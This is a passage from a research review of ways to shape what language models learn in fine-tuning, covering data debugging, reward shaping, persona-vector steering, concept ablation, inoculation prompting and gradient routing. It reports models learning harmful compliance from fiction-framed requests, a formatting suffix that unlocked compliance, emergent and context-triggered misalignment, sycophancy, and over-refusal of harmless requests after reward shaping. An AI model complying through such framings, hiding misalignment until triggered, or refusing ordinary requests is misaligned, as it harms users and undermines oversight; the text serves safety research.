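To check the forecasts, the researchers trained the Llama model on Dolci with DPO. They sampled its answers to Dolci prompts before and after training and measured how much each feature cluster had changed. A linear fit to the forecasts explained 90% of the variation in the measured changes (R² = 0.9). For the version that starts from prompts, R² was 0.58. The researchers measured both figures on Llama trained on Olmo's data, not on Olmo itself.

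An R² of 0.9 is high, but the test is easier than it sounds. The test prompts came from the training data, and DPO raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, so features of the chosen answers should become more common. The same sparse autoencoder also produced both the forecast and the measurement, so both would miss any change it has no feature for. Still, the result shows that a developer can learn the general direction of change without a training run.

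Goodfire argues that this beats having a language model read the dataset, because such a reader "has to guess what will be learned". The R² doesn't test that claim. Some outside evidence comes from *where do llm values come from* (2026), a study from the MATS programme that compared ways to predict changes in 265 values, such as "luxury" and "trauma responsiveness". The forecasts used activations, gradients or a separate text-embedding model, which turns a text into a vector that represents its meaning. Most forecasts did better than chance. Activations worked better for DPO, and embeddings worked better for supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers).

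One case favours Goodfire's argument. A model trained on buggy code expressed some safety-related values less. The embeddings captured only ordinary programming questions and did not predict this change, while activations predicted it moderately well. But the MATS researchers call their overall results "somewhat inconclusive". Many of the values correlate with how often a model refuses requests, so a method that detects only a change in refusals would appear to predict values well in general.

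### More compliance with harmful requests

Some of the strongest warnings concerned groups of pairs in Dolci that reward compliance with unsafe requests. Many of these pairs present the request as fiction. In one, the prompt describes an invented world without ethics and asks the model to play a rogue AI and find a dealer. The chosen answer plays along, while the rejected one refuses. A model refused to explain an illegal handgun modification for a supposed thriller novel before DPO, but tried to help afterward.

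Ai2 (2026) accepts the diagnosis and attributes part of the increase in harmful compliance to such Dolci examples. Its article describes Goodfire's experiments but doesn't report repeating them. The MATS study of values independently found the same pattern. Olmo 3 7B became safer when Ai2 fine-tuned it on example answers and less safe during DPO.

To correct this, Bhalla and colleagues computed a refusal direction from the model before DPO, using the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, as in activation steering. They scored each answer by how far its activations pointed along this direction. One fix was to drop the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer's score exceeded the chosen answer's by the most. In most of these pairs, the rejected answer refuses and the chosen one complies.

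Another fix, reward shaping, keeps every pair and adds a fixed amount inside the loss:

loss = −log σ(β × margin + λ(s⁺ − s⁻))

Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the standardised refusal scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Suppose the chosen answer complies, the rejected one refuses, and s⁺ − s⁻ is −1. With λ = −2, the added amount is +2, so σ starts at 0.88 instead of 0.5 and the pair's initial push falls from 0.5 to 0.12. The added amount already accounts for most of the preference, much as the offset b did in the two-weight model of pirate speech. If the chosen answer refuses instead and s⁺ − s⁻ is +1, the added amount is −2 and the push rises to 0.88. Reward shaping with a negative λ can therefore teach more refusal than the data alone would, whereas filtering can only remove some of what the data teaches.

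| Model | Measure | Before DPO | Plain DPO | 5% of pairs dropped | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful answers | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 88.8% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 84.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Harmful answers | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 89.6% | 98.0% | 93.2% | 80.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Harmful answers | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
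| | Harmless requests answered | 90.0% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 96.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | Harmful answers | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 88.4% | 97.6% | 94.0% | 85.6% |

The researchers trained Tulu 3 70B, an older Ai2 model, on its own set of 337,000 pairs instead of Dolci. DPO made all four models more likely to give harmful answers, though the rise for Olmo 3 7B was only 1.2 percentage points.

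The fixes did little harm to general ability. Across 17 reasoning and mathematics tests, plain DPO raised Olmo 3 7B's average accuracy from 54.1% to 62.9%, compared with 63.3% for DPO with filtering and 64.0% for DPO with reward shaping. For all four models, both fixes stayed within 1.1 points of plain DPO.

The drawback is that Olmo 3 7B refused almost a fifth of harmless requests after reward shaping, compared with 2% after plain DPO and about a tenth before DPO. Goodfire presents its debugging as an improvement in both safety and performance. Harmful answers and test accuracy did improve, but that description leaves out refusals of harmless requests. The table also gives the best setting for each method, which the researchers chose from several for the two smallest models. The most convincing result is for Olmo 3.1 32B, where they tried only one setting per method. Reward shaping cut that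 model's harmful answers from 14.3% to 3.4%, and it still answered 96.4% of harmless requests.

### Lessons that survived the fixes

The version that starts from prompts turned up behaviours that few people would think to test for. In one group of pairs, the prompts request fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills nearby fish. The chosen answers contain the scene and the rejected ones are refusals. In another group, the chosen answers praise the user for confused questions about physics. In a third, they include web links on sensitive subjects.

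Bhalla and colleagues could find these lessons but mostly couldn't remove them from Llama. Across 100 prompts about sensitive subjects, the number of broken links rose from 37 before DPO to 412 after it. Dropping 9,732 pairs with links in the chosen answer reduced it only to 354. Praise for muddled physics questions rose from 1.32 to 2.18 on a seven-point scale, and the strongest reward shaping reduced it to 1.80. Removing the whole fan-fiction group left that behaviour slightly more common than plain DPO did. Only the improvement in links was statistically reliable.

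The fan fiction probably survived because the earlier fine-tuning data contains many more of the same stories. More generally, the researchers blame their assumption that a preference is a sum of independent concepts. They tested that assumption by trying to suppress one formatting habit at a time, such as bold text or emoji, and most methods suppressed the other habits too. Methods based on sparse autoencoder features were more selective but had less effect overall.

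The same methods worked well on a behaviour that the researchers had planted. They rewrote about 5% of the training data so that the answers kept mentioning goblins, and the resulting model brought up goblins in half of its answers to benchmark questions. Each of the four kinds of fix greatly reduced this. The researchers also used reward shaping to add a trait, by favouring poetic language in about 6,400 creative-writing pairs. A language-model judge rated the resulting model's creative writing higher, and the model's other answers barely changed.

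### Tracing a known fault in OLMo 2

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, April 2026) starts instead with a fault in a finished model. OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Ai2 model, refused certain harmful requests before and after DPO, but after DPO it often complied if the request ended with a formatting instruction. For a request to spread false information about a competitor, adding "(no more than 50 words)" raised compliance from 0% to 95%.

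The researchers collected 150 requests that the model refused before DPO but complied with afterward. For each request, they ran both answers through the pre-DPO model, averaged the activations over each answer, and subtracted the refusal's average from the compliant answer's. They used the mean of these 150 differences as their probe, which is a direction rather than a fitted classifier. They then computed the same difference between the chosen and rejected answers in each of 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched the probe. The method extends earlier work on screening data with persona vectors.

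Dropping the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the dataset, and repeating DPO cut harmful compliance by 63%. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs instead cut it by 78% but slightly lowered the score on a school mathematics test. Both changes slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. The evaluation used 120 prompts from real conversations, all in the narrow format that had revealed the fault.

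The probe did better here than rankings by a language model or by gradients, although both did better than the probe when the researchers dropped the fewest pairs. Scoring the dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the language model. The largest reduction, 84%, came from dropping every pair with an answer from any of four of the 20 language models that had written the data. But each ranking method picked a different four, so the result is weak evidence that those models were the source of the problem.

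A ranking like this also leaves part of the fault unexplained. Every behaviour has a most influential example and a least influential one, as *where do llm values come from* points out. Dolci contains some pairs that reward refusal and others that reward compliance, and the ranking can't show why the model learned to comply. A developer can still use it to choose which pairs to remove, then retrain to see whether removing them was enough.

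### When removing data works

Removing the training examples that appear to teach a behaviour is often not enough to stop a model from learning it. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Rosser and Lee, 2026) tested filtering on seven behaviours that Olmo 3 7B shows after supervised fine-tuning, including bold formatting, giving both sides of an argument, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. Rosser and Lee ranked 25,000 training examples by their apparent influence on each behaviour, using a language-model judge, probes, activations and gradients. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and compared it with one trained after the same number of examples had been removed at random.

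For almost every behaviour except refusal, targeted removal did no better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible didn't make the model use such phrases less. Taking every bold marker out of the training text didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text. A model fine-tuned only on programming problems still gave both sides of arguments and leaned liberal.

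The ranking methods themselves could find bad data. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 harmless examples with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause the kind of broad misalignment that Nadaf studied. A model trained on the unfiltered mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. When they removed 6,000 examples chosen using the language-model judge, the rate fell to 0%. It fell to 2.7% when they used the probe instead, and to 13.9% when they chose the examples at random.

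Their best explanation is that the model had already learned most of the seven behaviours as parts of a general assistant character. Before fine-tuning, Ai2 had trained it on a large mixture that included instructions and worked reasoning. Almost any further training on helpful answers may bring out the whole character, including habits that the new examples don't show. Refusal was an exception, since training on programming alone didn't increase it but adding back the examples with the highest refusal scores did.

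One exception is telling users that their feelings are valid. The model also seemed to learn this in fine-tuning, but filtering didn't remove it. The model was also a low-compute approximation of Ai2's published model. It gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published model, so small changes in its habits are harder to measure.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, fits the idea that fine-tuning mostly brings out existing abilities. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on only the 5% of a conversation dataset that scored safest on an internal direction. The resulting model followed instructions as well as one trained on all the data and scored lower for "evil" answers. However, the full dataset had raised harmful outputs by only about 2%, so there wasn't much harm to remove.

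Filtering seems to work when a behaviour depends on an identifiable part of the data and the model wouldn't learn it from anything else. The planted financial advice meets both conditions, and refusal seems to meet them well enough for filtering to help. The fan fiction fails the second condition because the model had already been trained on the stories.

The type of training may matter too. Bhalla and colleagues reduced formatting habits in DPO by leaving the relevant tokens out of training, but Rosser and Lee found that removing bold markers had no effect in supervised fine-tuning. DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so without that difference the model has much less to learn. Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected answer, and any helpful example may bring out the assistant's other habits. This is a guess, because nobody has compared the two stages directly on the same behaviours.

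### Correcting before the run

Predictive data debugging is feedforward control, as in the boiler example. Bhalla and colleagues computed the refusal scores once, using the model from before DPO, so each pair kept the same offset throughout training, no matter how compliant the model became. DPO does respond to the current margin, but the margin doesn't show why the model prefers the chosen answer.

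A forecast can warn a developer before the first training run, which may avoid retraining, the largest cost in Rosser and Lee's project. The OLMo 2 method needs a finished model that already misbehaves, so it provides feedback between runs, as a better-informed version of McGrath's "guess-and-check".

The researchers set the correction in advance, fixing λ for each run, and compared the finished models. In Olmo 3 7B, the strongest reward shaping made the model refuse more harmless requests than it had before DPO. A controller that measured refusals during the run could have weakened the correction once they passed a chosen level.

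A fixed readout can also become outdated as the model changes, which happened in Fel and colleagues' bird experiment. That seems to have been a smaller problem here, since the original refusal direction still steered the models much as before after DPO with filtering or reward shaping.

Goodfire writes that some of its fixes work by "correcting course during training", but it set all the published offsets in advance. The company plans to extend the readout to live training runs to show which concepts are growing stronger. The readout would then provide the sensor that a closed loop needs, but something would still have to adjust the data or the offsets in response.

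## Steering a model's activations while it is fine-tuned

Researchers can also change a model's activations while it trains, without changing the data, as filtering does, or the loss, as reward shaping does. They have mostly tried this against emergent misalignment, the failure Nadaf studied, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour changes how a model behaves on unrelated subjects.

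### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on 6,000 coding answers that contained undisclosed security holes. Nadaf recounts that the models began praising dictators and recommending crimes. The misalignment rate was 20% on eight selected questions but only 6% on a set of 48, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which questions were used. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The misalignment seems to have depended more on what the code implied about its author than on the code itself.

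Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model, on 7,049 harmful answers to medical questions. They asked it the eight questions many times and had another language model judge the answers. When they trained all the weights, 21.7% of the answers were coherent and misaligned. Training all the weights on insecure code instead gave 0.3%. The figure for code rose to 3.4% with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

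More openly harmful data doesn't always cause more misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt's extreme-sports advice scored highest for explicit harm but produced a misalignment rate of 6.4%, less than a third of the medical figure. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports some broad misalignment even from training on unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The effect is also less general than the first reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied models with 4 to 671 billion parameters and, by Nadaf's account, found that the effect largely fails to reproduce across open models.

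Steering a misaligned model after fine-tuning only partly repairs it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the finished model towards honesty lowered the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. Nadaf found that removing the persona directions throughout fine-tuning prevented all of the misalignment, but removing them from a finished model as it answered eliminated only about a third.

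### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automatic procedure can find a persona vector from only a plain description of a trait, such as sycophancy. The procedure prompts the model to show the trait and then its opposite. The vector v is the difference between the average activations in the two cases, as in activation steering.

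Researchers monitor fine-tuning by running the same prompts through the model before and after training and measuring how far the average activation has moved along v. Movement towards the trait is a sign that the model may now show more of it.

Chen and colleagues screen data with a measure called projection difference, which is the average position of the training answers along v minus the average position of the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the training answers average 2.5 and the model's own answers average 0.5, the difference is 2, and training should pull the model towards the trait. The subtraction keeps the measure from flagging a dataset just because its subject matter lies along v.

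In a related measurement, Drake and Eberstadt looked at how steeply the training loss changed along a misalignment direction in models they had already fine-tuned on four datasets. The slope was 0.004 for insecure code, 0.106 for extreme sports, 0.130 for financial advice and 0.150 for medical advice, and the misalignment rates rose in the same order. But they tested only four datasets with one run each, and they measured the slope after training, so the result doesn't show that it can predict misalignment beforehand.

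Nadaf instead took a reading at the first training step, measuring how far that step would favour a misaligned answer over an aligned one for each test question. The reading correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the change that training produced over as many as 375 steps. However, most of this correlation arose because some questions are easier to shift than others under any training, so it doesn't show that the reading can identify a dangerous dataset.

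A persona vector can also cause a trait even when fine-tuning produces that trait through a different direction. Drake and Eberstadt built a persona vector using Chen and colleagues' procedure, and adding it to the original chat model made 11.5% of answers misaligned. Removing it from the model trained on bad medical advice didn't reduce misalignment, but removing a direction taken from that model's own answers cut misalignment roughly in half. A monitor that tracked only the persona vector might have missed much of the change.

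Drifting meanings may be a less serious problem for broad traits. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted vectors at successive points in pretraining and used them to steer the finished chat model. Early vectors generally still worked in OLMo 3. In Apertus-8B, another open model, early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly worked too, but those for "evil" were almost useless if extracted before 13 trillion tokens of training.

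### Supplying the trait during training

Preventative steering adds a vector v, scaled by a coefficient c, to the activations on every forward pass of fine-tuning. After training, the researchers test the model without the vector.

Pushing a model towards a bad trait during fine-tuning can keep it from learning that trait, because the push shrinks the gradient that would teach it. Suppose a flattering training answer contains the word "brilliant" at a point where the model gives it a probability of 0.1. The gradient raises that word's score in proportion to 1 minus the probability, or 0.9. If adding a sycophancy vector to the activations raises the probability to 0.6, that figure falls to 0.4. The vector already supplies much of the flattery in the training answer, so training changes the weights less to produce it. Anything the vector doesn't supply, such as the facts in the answer, still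 produces a gradient.

This is the offset b from the two-weight model of pirate speech. Chen and colleagues also tried penalising movement along the vector, and Nadaf reports that with such a penalty the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. This matches the two-weight model when only one weight is penalised.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested the method on a task where the wanted and unwanted effects of training are hard to separate. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each phrased in 20 ways. The model's earlier training supports new facts no better than invented ones, so learning new facts can also make the model more likely to make things up.

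Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more. With enough preventative steering to return hallucination to its original level, accuracy was 79%. When Chen and Arditi instead subtracted the vector from the finished model until hallucination fell to the same level, accuracy was 37%. Preventative steering also preserved the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The 14-point loss in accuracy is still substantial, since the training was meant to teach those facts.

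Chen and Arditi also steered during training on harmless data. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their usual levels to about zero, even when the model had generated the training answers itself and so had nothing new to learn from them. In the two-weight model, if the data requires none of the trait and the offset adds 0.5, the weights learn −0.5. This overcorrection was desirable because both traits are faults, but it would be less desirable for a trait like caution, which a model can have too little of.

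In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) report an independent audit on three models. They fine-tuned each model on data showing sycophancy or hallucination, using steering coefficients from 0 to 3. Without steering, trait expression reached 89% to 100%. The table shows how much of the trait remained at the strongest setting, and how often attacks from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, succeeded.

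| Model | Trait | Trait expression at c = 3 | Attack success, c = 0 | Attack success, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 percentage points in any series of runs, so the models stayed about as capable. But the steering removed much less of the trait than expected from Chen and Arditi's results. One possible reason is that Tang and colleagues steered a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them. The training data also differed.

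Surprisingly, hallucination steering changed refusals far more than hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals and that steering partly reversed this. With sycophancy steering, Qwen2.5-14B's attack success rate on HarmBench ended where it began, but its compliance with unsafe requests on another test rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences, especially small ones, may be noise.

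Drake and Eberstadt ran the experiment in reverse, subtracting a misalignment direction while training models on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32B model. This resembles the two-weight model, where an offset of −0.5 makes the weights learn 1.5. Random directions of the same size didn't increase misalignment, and the pattern held across three training runs at each model size. The experiment supports the explanation behind preventative steering, though it didn't test adding the direction on the same medical data.

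### Fixed strength and measured strength

Preventative steering is open-loop with respect to the trait. Gradient descent does respond to the error that remains with the vector in place. But the researchers choose the steering coefficient c before the run, and they learn how much of the trait the model has acquired only when they test it without the vector. Tang and colleagues found the right coefficient hard to guess. On Llama, hallucination steering reduced the attack success rate to 14.5% at a coefficient of 2.25, but the rate rose to 22.0% at 3.

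*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a controller for steering robot-control models after training. At each moment, the controller measures the current value of a concept, compares it with a target, and adjusts the steering strength. To make a robot move higher, for example, the target is twice its starting height. According to the paper, a constant strength often disrupts the robot's task because it doesn't adjust to changes in the surroundings.

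The same idea could work in training. Suppose fitting the data requires a trait strength of 1 and the offset supplies 0.5, so the weights learn the remaining 0.5. A controller could briefly turn the steering off, measure the learned 0.5, and add half of it to the offset. Repeating this would raise the offset to 0.75 and then 0.875, while the learned trait shrank to 0.25 and then 0.125. On harmless data, the weights would settle at −0.5 and the same rule would lower the offset, avoiding the overcorrection. Neither Chen and Arditi nor Tang and colleagues adjusted the strength in this way. A controller would also need a reliable measure of the trait, and Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this measure should also track refusals.

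*VSPO* (2026) extends steering to reinforcement learning and uses it to help a model learn a trait, whereas preventative steering supplies a trait so that the model won't learn it. In *VSPO*, steering makes the model's sampled answers vary in how much they show the chosen behaviour, and training uses that variation to make the behaviour more persistent and easier to control.

### Removing a concept from the activations

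Concept ablation fine-tuning, from Casademunt and colleagues (2025), takes a concept away during training instead of supplying it. Goodfire's essay names it as another of McGrath's inspirations. If v is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, the model trains with

activation used in training = h − ⟨h, v⟩v

where h is the original activation. As with preventative steering, the researchers test the finished model without the intervention.

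Steering differs from deleting the concept's part of the gradient, because after that deletion training can still make later layers rely more on the concept. Suppose an activation is (2, 1), with the concept in the first coordinate, and a later layer multiplies the coordinates by 0.5 and 0.3 and adds the results to get 1.3. If the target is 2, the error is −0.7, and the gradient for the first multiplier is −0.7 × 2 = −1.4. Training therefore raises that multiplier, and the layer relies more on the concept. Deleting the concept's part of the gradient on its way back to earlier layers doesn't change this update, because the later layer still receives the concept.

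Ablation changes the activation itself to (0, 1). The gradient for the first multiplier is then the error times 0, so the multiplier doesn't change and the layer has to fit the data some other way. Training therefore can't strengthen the link between the concept and the output, at least at that layer.

Drake and Eberstadt report that the method reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. They also ran a simpler version on the general Qwen2.5-32B, removing a single direction in the later layers during LoRA training on insecure code. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction left them at 4.4%. The model still learned most of the narrow behaviour. Its coherent coding answers contained insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% when the random direction was removed.

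That is a better outcome than Nadaf's, where the ablation prevented both the narrow behaviour and the broad misalignment. The data may explain the difference. A model needn't have a malicious character to write careless code without comment, but giving reckless advice may be part of the character that Nadaf removed.

Ablating a direction didn't backfire in Nadaf's experiment, even though the data was openly bad advice. Drake and Eberstadt warn that removing a direction could backfire on openly harmful data, because subtracting it made the medical model worse. Subtraction removes a fixed amount, so the weights can change to produce more and make up for the loss. They can't offset ablation this way, because it removes however much is present.

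In Nadaf's experiment, misalignment was still absent after a second pass through the data. Nadaf reports that the penalty in *BLOCK-EM* worked at first, but misalignment returned during a second pass. Ablation can also fail, as it did when Fel and colleagues' small networks rebuilt the removed feature in another form. The outcome probably depends on whether the network can easily fit the data without the concept.

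The amount that ablation removes changes with the model, because ⟨h, v⟩ is measured again on every forward pass. But the direction stays fixed, and nobody checks during the run whether the model is learning the trait in other directions. Choosing the directions also takes work. Nadaf notes that the method needs a fine-tuned model that has already become misaligned, and Schreiber and Goldstein add that people must interpret the features separately for each model.

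### Asking for the behaviour in the prompt

Inoculation prompting, which two groups published in October 2025, needs no access to activations. Trainers add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training data, then leave it out when they use the model. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers in Spanish and capital letters. When the instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English and still often used capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

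The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code, examples of gaming a scoring procedure, and the unpopular tastes. The models still learned each narrow behaviour. The effect depends on the instruction's meaning. For the insecure-code data, a prompt describing subtle errors in the model's code worked, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the errors did not.

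Tan and colleagues think that the prompt makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model in general. To test this, they first taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The effect was weaker in the same test with an assistant called Alice, who writes in capitals. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that prompts that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training gave better protection during training. A larger offset would have the same effect in the two-weight model.

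Drake and Eberstadt confirmed the effect on insecure code. With a prompt that described the code as a legitimate security exercise, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 0%, and two further runs also produced none. The share of insecure code fell too, from 27.8% to 9.7% of coherent coding answers. Unlike the general prompt about malice, this prompt included a request for the insecure code itself, so it probably also inoculated the model against writing insecure code.

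McGrath calls inoculation prompting open-loop because the prompt never changes. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, he added that the prompt doesn't help with the data that isn't about exploiting a reward. Trainers can match the prompt to the data. Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were half Spanish and half French, adding an instruction about Spanish only to the Spanish half, and the model learned to answer in French. But they knew beforehand which half was which, so this is feedforward control.

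An inoculated model can also retain the unwanted trait but show it only in some contexts. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt about the kind of code the model writes could bring back broad misalignment, even though the prompt didn't ask for it. A test with ordinary prompts would miss this. Nadaf cites a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues that also found misalignment that stayed hidden until something in the context triggered it.

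Schreiber and Goldstein prefer to stop training early, which changes neither the data nor the activations and works on closed models. They point to a possible sensor from Fierro and Roger (2025), who compared weight updates during fine-tuning with a misalignment direction. The cosine between the two can reveal emergent misalignment during the run without sampling the model's answers. Stopping training when the cosine passed a threshold would close the loop, although stopping would be the only possible correction. So far, the evidence for this sensor comes only from 7-billion-parameter models.

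## Choosing which internal structures form during training

Preventative steering and concept ablation both need a direction that the model already uses for the trait. Other researchers try to choose where in a network a capability forms, or which of several possible mechanisms training produces. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that people normally specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

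### Sending a lesson to a chosen place

In the two-weight model of pirate speech, deletion failed because w2 learned whatever w1 couldn't. Gradient routing uses this effect. An engineer who planned to discard w2 would want this result, because setting w2 to 0 would remove all the pirate speech, and w1 could meanwhile learn arithmetic from other texts.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. They multiply the gradient at chosen activations by a mask m that depends on the training example:

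routed gradient = m × gradient

When the mask value m is 1, training proceeds as usual. When m is 0, no gradient from that example passes back through the activation to the weights that produce it. Suppose two units each have a gradient of −0.6 on a sentence about viruses. A mask of (0, 1) changes the gradients to 0 and −0.6, so the sentence updates the weights leading into the second unit but not those leading into the first. The mask doesn't change the forward pass, so the network still uses both units to make its prediction.

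The largest model in the original work had 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed the gradients of 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 units in each of its first eight layers. Deleting those units after training damaged the whole model, raising its loss on ordinary web text by 1.9. A short fine-tuning run on web text repaired most of the damage. The researchers then retrained the model on two documents about hazardous biology. Its loss on other documents of that kind was still up by 0.18, compared with 0.03 on web text.

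The increase was almost as large when Cloud and colleagues left the 20 chosen tokens out of the measurement, so the deleted units had learned about more than those words. They call this absorption. Once the chosen units are useful for virology, they also reduce the error on related unlabelled text, much as the offset b did in the two-weight model, which leaves the rest of the network with less to learn.

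Absorption also helped in a small reinforcement-learning test, in which an agent moved around a grid towards diamonds or ghosts. The researchers could see which one it reached in only some episodes, and used those episodes to train a separate module for each goal. With 5% of the squares observed, the diamond module did about as well as the comparison methods did with six times as much observation.

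### Larger models and missing labels

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, develops a version called selective gradient masking. The method reserves some weights in every layer for the unwanted subject, here biology, and applies a fixed rule to each kind of text.

| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Whole network | Biology weights only |
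| Labelled as something else | Biology weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All weights |

Backpropagation runs normally, and the mask then removes the unwanted weight updates. In the earlier version, a mask on an activation also changed the gradients of the layers before it, and some later weights could still learn from the masked text.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units in each layer for biology. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring information from other tokens to the current one.) After they set the reserved weights to zero, the model was worse at biology than a model trained without the biology articles, and worse even than one trained without the medicine, chemistry and earth science articles as well. Relearning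 biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as for the more strictly filtered model. A model treated with a standard unlearning method after training needed 50.

A second experiment measured how much the rest of the network still learns from unlabelled text. The researchers trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, aiming to remove its Spanish afterwards, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, though its training data had included 144 million unlabelled ones. The leakage was therefore about 0.7%, and it fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

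*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on models with up to 5 billion parameters. The researchers added a small module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch the modules on or off separately, so one training run gives models with different combinations of knowledge. At every model size, switching off a subject's modules gave results close to those from leaving that subject's data out of training.

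With complete labels, though, routing had little advantage over the simpler method of training LoRA adapters on top of a model that had never seen the four subjects. Routing did better when the researchers labelled only half of the data. The routed model's loss on the removed subjects then matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering or LoRA, because both of those methods treated unlabelled virology as general text.

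These methods all need training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) adapted the idea to models that already have the knowledge. The researchers used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In each layer, they copied the eight experts used most for hazardous text relative to general text. They trained only the copies on hazardous text, and trained the original experts on general text with the copies switched off. Then they removed the copies and applied a conventional unlearning method to the remaining model.

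This cut the accuracy of the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on a test of hazardous biology from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing would give 25%. Putting the copies back raised it to 80.8%, which is good evidence that the knowledge had moved into them. The whole procedure also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 82.4% to 77.2%. The headline figure from Jin and colleagues, a loss of less than 3 points, covers only the removal of the copies.

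The removal also held up fairly well when the researchers fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions. Hazardous-biology accuracy rose to 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for the best of the conventional unlearning methods. On another model, Intern-S2, it rose from 29.6% to 55.0%. The copies stayed attached during this fine-tuning and absorbed some of the updates, and the researchers removed the copies afterward. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the copies, so the result applies to a developer's own post-training and is weaker evidence about fine-tuning by a hostile user.

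Gradient routing suits knowledge that comes from recognisable texts. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a harmful ability from a useful one when the two overlap. Sycophancy looks like such a case because it is closely tied to ordinary helpfulness.

### Patterning

Patterning changes how much weight each piece of training data receives, without modifying the gradients. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, define it as the reverse of interpretability. A researcher starts with the internal structure they want and works out which data would produce it. Wang and Murfet developed the method at Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms in networks during training.

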